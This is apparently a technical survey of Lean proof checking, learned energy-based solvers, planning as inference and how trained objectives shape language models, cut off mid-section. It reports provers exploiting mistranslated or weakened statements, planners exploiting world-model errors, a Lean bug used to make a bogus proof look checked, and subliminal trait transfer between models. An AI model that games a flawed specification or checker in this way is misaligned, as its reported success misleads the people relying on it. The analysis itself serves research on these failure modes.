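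In August 2026, Anthropic used a team of agents running its model Claude to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. People wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the theorem. A mathematician can rely on the resulting 13 million lines without trusting the agents' reasoning, as long as the statement, the definitions behind it and the checker are right. Checkers occasionally fail. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a Lean bug, since patched, to make a bogus proof look checked.

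### Translating a request into constraints

Most people with a scheduling problem can't write an integer program, so researchers use language models to translate the problem into a form a solver can use. Logic-LM and SatLM, both from 2023, turn a reasoning problem into formal logic and leave the deduction to a solver. For optimization problems, OptiMUS uses a language model to write the variables, constraints and solver code.

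With this arrangement, the language model can still make mistakes in the encoding, but not in the deduction. Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the language model for another attempt, which helps when an encoding doesn't run. But all four encodings in the table above run. Three return a roster, and the solver's output doesn't show which one is intended.

Formal mathematics has the same problem, and researchers have started counting the errors. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk: Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives the example of a Lean file stating that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as well-formed. But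 Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Someone would discover that error as soon as they tried to prove the statement and failed, much like the roster with no solution. An error that makes a statement weaker is harder to notice because the proof still goes through. Xena discusses a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked those for the most irregular groups. Xena argues that the best evidence for the statement is that a proof of it exists. The proof is good evidence that the list isn't missing a group, since the theorem would then be false. It is much weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much, since that would only make the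 theorem easier to prove.

### How often formal statements are wrong

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, many of them accompanied by Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13%, have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and some of the formalizations seem to have been unfinished. The 13% therefore measures how often the Lean code covers less than a reader might expect, not how often a translation into Lean is wrong. Nobody had systematically compared the remaining statements with their papers.

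In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman looked directly for wrong translations in five collections of Lean problems used to test theorem-proving models, and in later versions of those collections. Automatic checkers flagged 4,833 possible faults in about 10,000 statements and produced machine-checkable evidence for 398. These totals count some problems several times because the versions overlap. Half of the 398 came from one collection that declared statements as axioms, which lets a model prove a statement just by citing it.

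FormalMath, the largest collection, has 141 certified faults in 5,560 statements, or about one for every 40. The true share of faulty statements could be lower, because one statement can have several faults, or higher, because the checkers miss most errors of meaning.

Many of the flagged statements involve Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a value, so 2/0 is 0, and in the natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. A formula copied exactly from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean. Other translations leave out part of the problem, such as the question of when the two sides of an inequality are equal.

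A contradictory hypothesis is worse, because no object can satisfy it and the theorem is therefore true whatever it concludes. In one problem about the smallest period of a sequence, the translation required that no smaller number be a period. This ruled out every sequence, because zero is a smaller number and every sequence repeats after a shift of zero.

Even specialists can find it hard to decide whether a translation is faithful. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits a hypothesis they call essential, that the vector space is finite-dimensional. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses freely. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise.

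Incorrect problem statements can raise or lower test scores. Two theorem-proving models solved none of 20 problems with certified faults. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered scores.

A prover that searches for any valid proof will tend to find the easy proofs that a weak statement allows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system for Lean, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed that the problem was mistranslated until the proof turned out to be trivial. Checks such as testing for contradictory hypotheses can find some of these errors earlier.

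### Learning the constraints from examples

A learned energy avoids the translation step. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) introduces IRED, a system that learns an energy E(x, y) from pairs of a problem x and its solution y, such as an unfinished Sudoku puzzle and the finished board. The system isn't given explicit rules, such as the rule that a row can't contain two sevens.

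Training resembles that of a diffusion model. A program mixes random noise ε into the correct solution, and the network learns to make the slope of the energy match that noise:

minimize ‖∇_y E(x, √(1 − σ²) y + σε) − ε‖².

Here σ sets the amount of noise. Moving against the slope then removes noise and leads back towards the solution. IRED learns ten energies in this way, from a smooth one with heavy noise to a sharp one with little. Matching slopes near the solution doesn't ensure that the solution has the lowest energy overall, so a second loss compares the solution's energy, E⁺, with that of a corrupted copy, E⁻:

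minimize −log [exp(−E⁺) / (exp(−E⁺) + exp(−E⁻))].

To solve a new puzzle, the program starts from noise and repeatedly steps downhill, first on the smoothest energy and then on sharper ones. It keeps a step only if the energy falls.

After training on Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 numbers filled in, IRED solved 99.4% of similar ones. On harder puzzles with 17 to 34 numbers filled in, it solved 62.1%, against 28.6% for the best competing neural network and 10.3% for an ordinary diffusion model. These are good results for a system that had to learn the rules from its training puzzles. A conventional solver with the rules written in would solve all of these puzzles, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that IRED would probably be slower than an algorithm designed for a known task.

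### Adding small energies together

Written constraints are easy to reuse. The clause that limits A to two jobs works just as well in a problem with a thousand other clauses. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, tried to make learned energies reusable in the same way. They trained a network on a small piece of a problem and added up copies of its energy to cover the whole problem.

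For the 8-queens puzzle, which asks for eight queens on a chessboard with no two attacking each other, the network learned only that a correct row has one queen and seven empty squares. The total energy applies this network to every row, column and diagonal. For 3-SAT, in which each clause has three parts, the network learned to satisfy one clause. For graph colouring, it learned to give different colours to the two nodes joined by a single edge.

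Finding the minimum of such a sum is hard, so Oarga and Du run many candidates, or particles, at once, as in sequential Monte Carlo. At each of 100 steps, the program redraws the particles with probabilities proportional to exp(−E), adds a little noise and moves each one toward lower energy.

| Problem | Result with learned energies | Best rival in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 8 queens | 97 of 100 boards valid | 41 |
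| 3-SAT, 20 variables and 91 clauses | 91 of 100 solved | 58 |
| 3-SAT, 50 variables and 218 clauses | 43 of 100 solved | 37 |
| Colouring random graphs of 81 to 99 nodes | 29.2 conflicts on average | 53.8 |

The queens and SAT results used 1,024 particles. With 8 particles, the method found 9 valid boards instead of 97. Generating 25 boards with 1,024 particles took 85 seconds on a GPU, while competing methods took 1 to 33 seconds. A simple program that places queens one at a time and backtracks at each conflict can list all 92 solutions in well under a second.

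A SAT formula is solved only when every clause is satisfied. On larger formulas, the method satisfied 99.6% of the clauses on average, or all but about one of 218, but left more than half of the formulas unsolved. Its result on small formulas depended on additional training with complete solved problems. Without that training, the method used energies learned from single clauses and solved 57 of 100.

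The learned energy did worse at graph colouring than the comparison with other neural networks suggests. A valid colouring has no conflicts, and colouring nodes at random with k colours gives each edge a 1/k chance of one. On a benchmark graph with 1,629 edges and 13 colours, random colouring would therefore leave about 125 conflicts. The learned energy left 69, and the strongest competing network left 667, far worse than chance. On another graph, with 1,368 edges and 12 colours, the learned energy left 96 conflicts, against about 114 for random colouring.

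### Minima in the wrong place

A search for low energy can end at a wrong answer for two reasons. It may stop at a local minimum, where every small change raises the energy although an answer with lower energy exists elsewhere. More searching can fix this inference error. Or the wrong answer may have lower energy than the right one, and then better searching makes the wrong answer more likely. Researchers use the term "spurious minimum" for both cases.

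Oarga and Du went from 9 valid boards to 97 as they added particles, which suggests that local minima caused most of the early failures. Du and colleagues found a different cause for some of IRED's failures, where an invalid Sudoku board had a lower energy than the correct one.

Adding up learned energies makes false minima more likely as problems grow. Suppose a network gives every violated clause an energy of at least 1 and every satisfied clause an energy between 0 and ε, where 0 would be exact. With m clauses, the total energy can be as high as mε for a correct assignment and as low as 1 for an assignment that violates one clause. Correct assignments are certain to have lower energy only if mε is below 1, so ε must be below about 0.011 for 91 clauses and about 0.005 for 218. The errors of different clauses may partly cancel, but the penalty for one violation doesn't grow with the number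 of errors. Exact clause energies avoid this problem because satisfied clauses add nothing to the total.

The sum can also be misspecified even if every network is learned perfectly. In the queens puzzle, Oarga and Du used the row network for the diagonals too, which requires a queen on every diagonal. The real rule allows empty diagonals, and a solution with eight queens leaves seven of the chessboard's 15 diagonals in each direction empty. Oarga and Du point out the discrepancy and report that a single network worked better in practice than two networks with the right rules.

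The extra requirement can, in principle, give an invalid board a lower energy than any valid solution. Suppose the energy counted the rows, columns and diagonals that don't have exactly one queen. Every valid solution would score 14, because it leaves 14 diagonals empty. One valid solution has queens in rows 1, 5, 8, 6, 3, 7, 2 and 4 of columns 1 to 8. Adding two more queens in row 1, at columns 2 and 4, breaks the constraint on one row and two columns but fills four empty diagonals, so the invalid board scores 13. An exact solver minimizing this energy would therefore never return a valid solution.

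The learned version succeeded partly because a hand-written procedure enforces the true rule after the search. It uses the network's output to place queens one at a time until two conflict, so extra queens like these can't appear in the final answer. The system was right 97% of the time despite a serious error in the energy, so testing only the system would have missed an error that inspecting the energy would have revealed.

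### When more steps help

Extra computation helped IRED most on problems harder than those it trained on. In one experiment on the harder Sudoku puzzles, taking several downhill steps on each energy instead of one raised the success rate from 45.1% to 59.7%. The benefit was much smaller for inverting matrices, where going from 10 steps to 40 reduced the error on difficult matrices by about 2%.

More search barely improved graph colouring. On one family of large graphs, the average number of conflicts fell from 59.0 with 128 particles to 55.6 with 2,048, a difference well within the variation between graphs. If more search no longer helps and the answers are still wrong, the energy is a likely cause, although the particles may also keep ending up in the same local minima.

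*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), by Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, applies the same idea to language. A standard language model computes its next-token probabilities in one pass. An energy-based transformer starts from random probabilities, computes an energy for how well they fit the preceding text, and adjusts them over several steps to lower the energy. It can also start from several random points and keep the result with the lowest energy. Training adjusts the network so that the final probabilities predict the actual next token. This requires gradients of gradients, because the steps that lower the energy also use gradients.

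The new models improved up to 35% faster than standard transformers as the researchers increased data, model size and other inputs. Additional computation at each token improved their predictions on unfamiliar text by up to 29%. The standard transformer gained nothing because it had no way to use extra computation on a single token. Language models normally use extra computation by writing out intermediate reasoning, but all the models in this experiment were too small to benefit from that.

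Extra steps didn't always help. Gladstone and colleagues normally vary the step size at random during training. Without this variation, taking more steps made predictions on one test 1.5% worse, whereas with the full method it improved them by 7.2%. A network that always follows the same path downhill during training learns the energy mainly along that path, so a longer search can reach regions where the energy is meaningless.

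Adding random noise to the steps had a different tradeoff. Models trained without noise improved by 17.2% from more steps alone, more than twice as much as the full method, which includes noise. With several starting points and selection by energy, the full method did slightly better, at 18.7% compared with 17.0%. Noise exposes the network to more wrong answers in training, which seems to help it compare candidates even if it makes each search less effective.

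Later energy-based language models search very little. Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters that take a single downhill step on a hidden variable before predicting each token. These models did better than comparable standard models on most of 26 tasks. In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) redesigned the layers of a language model as steps on an energy and proved which settings make the energy fall, but those settings did not always give the best models.

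### What a low energy is evidence for

Gladstone and colleagues describe their energy as a verifier, but Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, while their energy measures how predictable a continuation is. The network learned it by predicting text, so more predictable continuations have lower energies. In their examples, words such as "the" and "but" have lower energies than "fox" and "problem". A popular misconception could likewise have a lower energy than a surprising truth. Putting an energy inside a language model doesn't make its objective more explicit, because the objective still comes from the training text.

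Even when the energy measures correctness, its value is hard to interpret. In Oarga and Du's experiments, valid 8-queens boards had an average energy of 130.8, boards with one misplaced queen averaged 137.3, and boards with eight randomly placed queens averaged 151.4. These averages rank the boards correctly, and the gaps are large compared with the variation. But recognizing 130.8 as the energy of a valid board requires knowing the energies of other solutions to the same problem, whereas zero violated constraints means a valid solution in every problem.

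Searching for a low-energy candidate also can't show that a problem has no solution, because even a long search that finds only high-energy candidates may have missed a better one. A SAT solver that finishes can prove that no solution exists.

The difference matters more as the search gets stronger. Suppose each run of a search has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer and a 1% chance of reaching a wrong answer with lower energy than the right one. The other runs reach wrong answers with higher energy. The table compares keeping the lowest-energy result with keeping any result that passes a check against the written rules.

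| Runs | Success when keeping the lowest energy | Success when checking the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 59% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

When a program can check each answer, the learned energy only has to suggest good candidates, and its false minima slow the search but don't affect correctness. Sudoku and SAT allow this because a short program can test any proposed answer. Theorem proving works the same way, with an unreliable model generating proofs that the kernel checks. In all of these cases, an error in the written rules can still let a wrong answer through. People who use a learned energy because they couldn't write the rules have no such check, so they have to choose among candidates by energy alone.

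## Planning as inference

A planner searches for a sequence of actions, so it must predict what each action will do and score the result. Planning as inference combines the prediction and the score in one tilted distribution over possible actions and outcomes. The designer's objective is then only part of the energy, and the planner can also lower the energy by assuming lucky outcomes, choosing actions that were already likely under its prior, or exploiting errors in its world model.

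### The energy of a trajectory

A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T. For a delivery van, a state could be its position and the time, and an action could be a turn. The behaviour prior π0(a | s) gives the probability of each action before any reward comes in, and the dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state. Multiplying them over all steps gives the base model:

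p0(τ) = π0(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × π0(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1}) P(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}).

Let R(τ) be the total reward along the trajectory, including a reward for the final state. The planner looks for a distribution q over trajectories:

maximize, over q: the average of R(τ) under q − λ × KL(q ‖ p0).

This is the penalized objective from reinforcement learning, with trajectories in place of texts, so its solution is again a tilted distribution:

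q*(τ) = p0(τ) exp(R(τ)/λ) / Z.

In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) derives the same distribution using Bayes' rule, which explains the name "planning as inference". Each step has an imaginary yes-or-no observation of whether it was "optimal", and the answer is yes with probability exp(r). The planner then infers which trajectory is likely to have occurred, given that every answer was yes.

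Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant turns the product into a sum of energies:

E(τ) = −Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − Σ log π0(aₜ | sₜ) − (1/λ) Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) − (1/λ) r_T(s_T).

As Dai and Du point out, the terms can come from different sources:

| Term | What lowers it | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Events that the world model considers likely | Learned from recorded interactions, or a written simulator |
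| Behaviour prior | Actions that demonstrators usually took | Learned from demonstrations, or a written default such as random actions |
| Rewards and costs | Short travel time, no collisions | Usually written |
| Goal | A final state near the target | Written, though a learned network may measure the distance |

Giving the van a new destination changes only the last term. A policy trained by reinforcement learning combines all four terms into one network, which selects actions without a search but needs retraining when the goal changes.

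### Planning for good luck

If every action has exactly one result, q* is a sensible target. The dynamics term rules out impossible trajectories, and the reward ranks the rest. The soft Bellman equation for text is an example of this case, because adding a token has only one possible result.

Random outcomes cause trouble. Suppose a safe act always pays 1, while a risky act pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The risky act pays −8 on average. Inference over whole trajectories with λ = 1 instead values it at

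log(0.1 × e^10 + 0.9 × e^−10) = 7.7.

If the prior makes both acts equally likely, q* gives the risky act a probability of 0.999. A system that acted this way would lose about 8 per decision.

The error arises because q is allowed to change the probabilities of outcomes as well as those of actions. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can control the dynamics but is penalized for departing from the true ones. Here, turning a 10% chance of winning into a near certainty incurs a penalty of log 10, or about 2.3, which leaves 10 − 2.3 = 7.7. Exact inference gives this answer even when the reward and world model are correct, so the fault is in the objective.

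Lowering the temperature λ makes the problem worse. Trajectory inference assigns an action the value λ log E[exp(r/λ)], which approaches the average reward as λ grows and the best possible reward as λ shrinks toward zero.

| λ | Value of the risky act under trajectory inference | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.8 | −8 |
| 10 | −5.1 | −8 |
| 1 | 7.7 | −8 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | −8 |

The safe act is worth 1 at every temperature, so inference prefers the risky one whenever λ is below about 4.

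The correction is to let q change only the actions. It must have the form

q(τ) = π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × π(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1}) P(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}),

with the true P and only π free to vary. The dynamics then cancel out of the KL penalty, which now measures only how far the policy departs from the prior. Working backwards from the last step gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], with V(s) = λ log Σ π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

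Uncorrected inference uses λ log E[exp(V(s′)/λ)] in place of E[V(s′)]. The corrected version still takes a soft maximum over the agent's actions, but it takes an ordinary average over outcomes, which the agent cannot control. With this correction, the risky act is worth −8, and at λ = 1 its probability falls from 0.999 to about 0.0001.

The correction requires knowing P. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) points out that reinforcement learning is about controlling an unknown system, and proposes K-learning, a modified framework that treats what the agent doesn't yet know as part of the inference problem.

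### Three ways to search for a plan

Most planners for learned world models assume deterministic dynamics. They search for a fixed sequence of actions, execute the first one or few, observe the result and plan again. This cycle is called model predictive control.

Suppose a cart has to move 2.2 metres, and a learned model predicts that a push of strength *a* moves it *a* metres. The energy is the squared distance between the predicted position and the goal, and λ = 1. A planner samples pushes of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which have energies of 4.84, 1.44, 0.04 and 0.64.

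**Path-integral control** replaces the current plan with a weighted average of the samples, using weights exp(−energy/λ). The weights here are 0.01, 0.24, 0.96 and 0.53, so the new push is 2.16. The program then draws new samples around the new plan and repeats. If the samples come from the prior, each round estimates the mean of q*. But the mean isn't always a good plan. When half of the good trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may hit it.

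**The cross-entropy method (CEM)** keeps only the samples with the lowest energy and fits a new normal distribution to them. Keeping the best two gives a distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the program draws the next set of samples from it. After the last round, CEM usually returns the mean.

**Gradient planning** starts from one plan and follows the energy's slope downhill, computing the slope through the world model. At a push of 0 the slope is −4.4, so a step size of 0.1 moves the push to 0.44. Repeating this step brings the push to 2.2.

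The sampling methods need far more predictions than gradient planning. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) counts 45,000 predictions each time the agent plans with a common CEM setting of 300 candidates, 30 rounds and five steps ahead. Gradient planning with 100 updates needs only 500, but it also has to compute gradients. Researchers have still tended to prefer CEM because gradient planners, although faster, are more sensitive to inaccuracies in the model (*Reconstruction or Semantics?*, 2026).

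Repeated rounds also weaken the prior. Each round of path-integral control starts from the distribution the previous round produced, so with exact updates, k rounds would multiply the original prior by exp(kR/λ). Thirty rounds would have the same effect as one round with the temperature λ divided by 30.

### How a planner exploits its world model

Suppose all the recorded pushes were between 0 and 1, and harder pushes make the cart's wheels spin, so the cart never moves more than 1 metre. The model fits its training data perfectly, but all three methods produce a push of about 2.2. The predicted energy for that push is zero, while the actual energy is 1.44.

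The planner compares plans by predicted energy and cannot detect when a prediction is wrong. A plan whose predicted energy is wrongly favourable therefore beats an equally good plan whose energy is predicted accurately. Near the training data, a good plan can improve the score only as much as is physically possible, but prediction errors far from the data can improve it beyond that limit. When a plan has several steps, a wrong prediction at one step also becomes the input to the next.

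Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, executed plans in a simulator to test a world model's predictions. They used DINO-WM, a latent world model in which a fixed image network turns each camera picture into a vector and a trained predictor estimates the next vector from the current one and an action. The energy is the squared distance between the predicted final vector and the goal picture's vector. They call the real distance, measured after running the plan in the simulator, minus the predicted distance the model-simulator gap. In a maze task, gradient planning steadily lowered the predicted distance but not the real one, so the gap grew. CEM had almost no gap with the same model.

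They tested two remedies. Online world modelling runs the gradient planner, executes its plans in the simulator and trains the world model on the results, which adds data for the states that its plans reach. Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. It takes recorded steps, changes the state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the original result. This is meant to make the energy smoother, with fewer false minima, but it also makes the model somewhat less accurate, because a slightly different action does have a slightly different result.

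The first four rows of the table give success rates in percent, and the last two give a similarity score for the final shape, where higher is better.

| Task | Gradient planning | With online training | With adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Steer a ball through a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Reach another room through a door | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
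| Reach a point with a two-joint arm | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Arrange a rope | 17.7 | – | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Arrange loose particles | 74.1 | – | 78.7 | 80.3 |

Each task had only 50 trials, so the gap between 98% and 92% in the maze is just three trials, but the improvements over ordinary gradient planning are much larger. The seventh task used real recordings of people moving, with 48 numbers per action. Over long horizons on this task, CEM didn't get as close to the target pose as either version of gradient planning, probably because random sampling covers such a large space poorly. On the block-pushing task, gradient planning took from seconds to a couple of minutes per plan, while CEM took from a few minutes to more than half an hour.

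Online training, the obvious remedy, mostly failed. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computation won't make gradient planning work without a smoother energy. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three tasks and one pass of extra training. It is also hard to reconcile with their maze results, where online training raised success from 68% to 88% without reducing the gap.

CEM can also exploit a model, depending on what CEM returns. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared standard CEM with a planner that executes the single candidate the model scores best. Both planners searched over "held" actions, where one sampled movement lasts five time steps. Held actions travel farther, so they can quickly leave the range of the training data. The table covers 24 block-pushing tasks.

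| Planner, with held actions | Successes | Predicted energy | Real energy | Movements outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, returns the mean of the best candidates | 21 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
| Returns the single best candidate | 6 | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

The model often badly overestimates the highest-scoring candidate, as with best-of-N. Averaging several high-scoring candidates tends to cancel their errors and keeps the plan closer to familiar actions.

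Many planning failures come from poor search rather than exploitation. The standard planners for three latent world models draw five small actions independently, and these partly cancel out, so the search rarely tries a large movement in one direction. Switching CEM to held actions cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 trials with the same models and energies. Yin and colleagues conclude that the search caused at least 55% of the original failures, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. A better search helped because the energy was still a good guide to the plans the search found.

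### When the goal is a distance in a learned space

Planners built on joint-embedding world models, which predict vectors rather than images, became an active research topic in 2026 and are central to Yann LeCun's proposed architecture. An engineer writes the goal term in these planners as "squared distance to the goal", but the encoder determines what that distance measures. According to *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026), CEM ranks candidates by this distance alone.

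In Singh's *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), an agent moving between two rooms reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The predictor didn't cause the drop, since the planner looked only 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the predictor's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

The fault was in the energy's distance term, which rose with the true distance to the goal up to about 80 units, stayed nearly flat, and then fell slightly beyond about 120. An agent more than about 120 units away could therefore lower its energy by moving away from the goal, and in 26 of the 37 failures the agent ended farther from the goal than it had started.

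Singh then changed only the energy. Reading each position out of the vectors with a linear formula and measuring the distance between positions raised success on distant goals from 26% to 88%. Using a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two pictures raised it to 98%. The network predicted straight-line distance less accurately, but it assigned higher energy to goals on the other side of the wall.

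On a version of the world model released by its original developers, the learned cost reached only 34% of distant goals, compared with 70% for the linear formula and 14% for the original distance. That version's predictions were further from the vectors of real pictures, and the cost network was less reliable on those predictions. The experiments cover one simple environment and one training run per model, but the diagnosis is convincing because replacing only the energy fixed most of the failures.

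A learned distance can also reflect features irrelevant to the task. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026), a plain joint-embedding planner succeeded on 72% of block-pushing tasks when the scene always looked the same, but on only 9% when it had 24 different appearances. A version that also learned to infer which action connects two observations succeeded on 77%. The plain planner probably did worse because its distance partly measured appearance, which no action can change.

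Planning with a latent world model can also fail when outcomes are random. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026), an agent can cross a patch of ice in 10 time units or walk around it in 20. It falls through on half its crossings, which uses up the whole 50-unit episode, so crossing takes 30 units on average. A model trained with squared error predicts the average of crossing and falling, a state that never occurs and shows no fall. The latent distance may also score a fallen agent near the goal as better than a safe one on the detour.

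The planner samples eight possible futures for each plan and scores them using a learned estimate of the time to reach the goal. The estimated time from one state to another can be shorter than the time back, as when falling into a hole is quick but climbing out is impossible. The table gives average success on four tasks.

| | Latent distance | Learned time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| One predicted future | 55% | 68% |
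| Eight sampled futures | 62% | 89% |

Sampling reveals the risk of a fall, but helps much less if the energy doesn't penalize falling. Letting the plan branch after an observation raised the result to 91%. Giving the one-future planner more than 20 times as many candidates barely helped on three of the four tasks. One limitation is that training relied on the simulator's record of positions to find moments when a random outcome might follow.

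The planner also has to take the arithmetic mean of the sampled times. Trajectory inference with λ = 1 would value the crossing at −log(0.5 × e^−10 + 0.5 × e^−50), or 10.7 time units, so it would cross the ice even with a perfect model of the risk.

### Diffusion and sequence-model planners

Some systems generate a plan much as an image generator makes a picture. Diffuser, which Dai and Du describe, trains a diffusion model on recorded sequences of states and actions. To plan, it removes noise from a whole trajectory at once. The designer can fix the first and last states, or guide the sampler with a learned estimate of the total reward. Guiding the sampler this way introduces the guidance errors seen in image models.

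Diffuser learns the dynamics and the behaviour prior as a single distribution, so a low probability can mean either that a trajectory is impossible or that nobody tried it. If the model gives a probability of one in a thousand to both an unusual but sensible detour and a path through a wall, and both earn the same reward, any reward large enough to make the detour likely also makes the path through the wall likely. A planner with separate terms for the dynamics and the behaviour prior could reject the path through the wall using the dynamics term alone.

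Decision Diffuser generates only the states and uses a second network to infer the actions between them. UniPi takes a similar approach with video. One model generates a video of the task from a written instruction, and a small network infers the robot's actions from successive frames. The instruction serves as the goal, and its effect on the plan depends on what the video model learned about such instructions.

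Trajectory Transformer and Decision Transformer are sequence models that treat states, actions and rewards as tokens. Trajectory Transformer searches among likely continuations for those with the highest predicted total reward. With Decision Transformer, the user specifies a total reward, and the model, without an explicit search, generates actions that tended to precede that total in its training data.

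Asking for a high reward can bring back the optimism error. Suppose the data contain 1,000 safe acts and 1,000 risky ones from the earlier example. About 100 of the risky acts yielded 10, and no safe act did. If a model learned these data perfectly and was asked for 10, it would always take the risky act and receive an average reward of −8. If asked for 1, it would take the safe act and receive 1. More data wouldn't change this, because every act that yielded 10 was risky.

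### What the behaviour prior protects and what it brings in

In the cart example, a behaviour prior fitted to recorded pushes between 0 and 1 would give a push of 2.2 almost no probability, so the planner would use several smaller pushes, whose results the model predicts correctly. The prior can also make up for omissions in the written cost function. If demonstrators never swung a robot arm at head height, the planner is unlikely to do so, even without a rule against it.

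Recorded behaviour can also supply skills that a short search misses. On three manipulation tasks in experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, a policy that imitated recorded behaviour beat every planner. In one task, the safe route around a pit first led away from the goal, and the planners looked only five steps ahead, with each step covering five small actions. On the ice task, however, imitation succeeded 40.5% of the time, while the researchers' planner succeeded 99.5% of the time.

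Levine notes that any behaviour prior can be moved into the reward. In the notation used here, this adds λ log π0(a | s) to the reward for each action. A learned prior is therefore a second reward function that nobody wrote, and it gives more reward to actions the demonstrators took more often, whether or not they had good reasons for them.

Suppose 99% of a company's drivers double-park at a certain stop, although parking legally is a minute faster because nobody has to come back and move the van. The world model wrongly includes a shortcut through a pedestrian passage, which drivers almost never tried. The reward is the negative of the predicted time in minutes.

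| Plan | Prior | Predicted minutes | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-park | 0.99 | 30 | 97.3% | 91.2% | 5.3% |
| Park legally | 0.01 | 29 | 2.7% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| False shortcut | 0.000001 | 25 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 93.2% |

The planner copies the drivers' bad habit at high temperatures and exploits the error in the world model at low ones. No temperature makes legal parking the most likely plan, because lowering the temperature λ weakens the prior's good and bad effects together.

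Adding a separate cost term of 10 minutes for double-parking, with λ = 1, raises the probability of legal parking to 99.3% and leaves the shortcut at 0.5%. But before adding it, the engineers have to notice that the planner is double-parking, since the time cost they wrote already favours legal parking.

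## Objectives trained into autoregressive models

The engineers in the parking example could add a penalty for double-parking because their planner adds up separate terms. A language model has no such terms to edit. Its developers choose training data, minimize the next-token loss, fit the model to human preferences and then apply reinforcement learning, and every stage adjusts the same parameters.

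Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as fitting a combined energy, which moves the cost of inference into training. Suppose two rounds of fine-tuning both reach their targets exactly, the first with reward r₁ and temperature λ₁, the second with r₂ and λ₂. The result is

π(y) = π0(y) exp(r₁(y)/λ₁ + r₂(y)/λ₂) / Z.

Running the finished model shows only the combined effect of the base model and both rewards, so an auditor with only that model can't tell a tendency of the base model from an effect of either reward. If the auditor also has a copy saved between the two rounds of training, they can separate the rewards, up to a constant, by subtracting log-probabilities.

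### Data and the next-token loss

A model that minimizes the next-token loss reproduces the proportions in its data. Suppose 70% of the texts on some topic repeat a misconception and 30% correct it. A model that states the misconception 70% of the time has an average loss of 0.61 nats on the deciding token, while one that states the truth 99% of the time has a loss of 3.23 nats. Training would therefore turn the truthful model into one that states the misconception 70% of the time. This can happen without anyone instructing the model to repeat the misconception, since the developers may have decided only to include a large collection of web pages.

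The loss also gives every token the same weight. If the probability of the one crucial token in a 1,000-token safety instruction falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the total loss rises by 2.2 nats. Raising the probability of each of the other tokens by about 0.2% cancels the increase. Training can leave a serious error in place because correcting it hardly changes the average loss.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, and reading such text may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that never mentions the trait. The trait the student picks up may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teachers whose traits were closely related colours. When the teacher's colour was vermilion, the student showed larger gains for red and scarlet than for vermilion.

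### Preference data

Most developers next collect pairs of answers and ask people, or another model, to choose the better one. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

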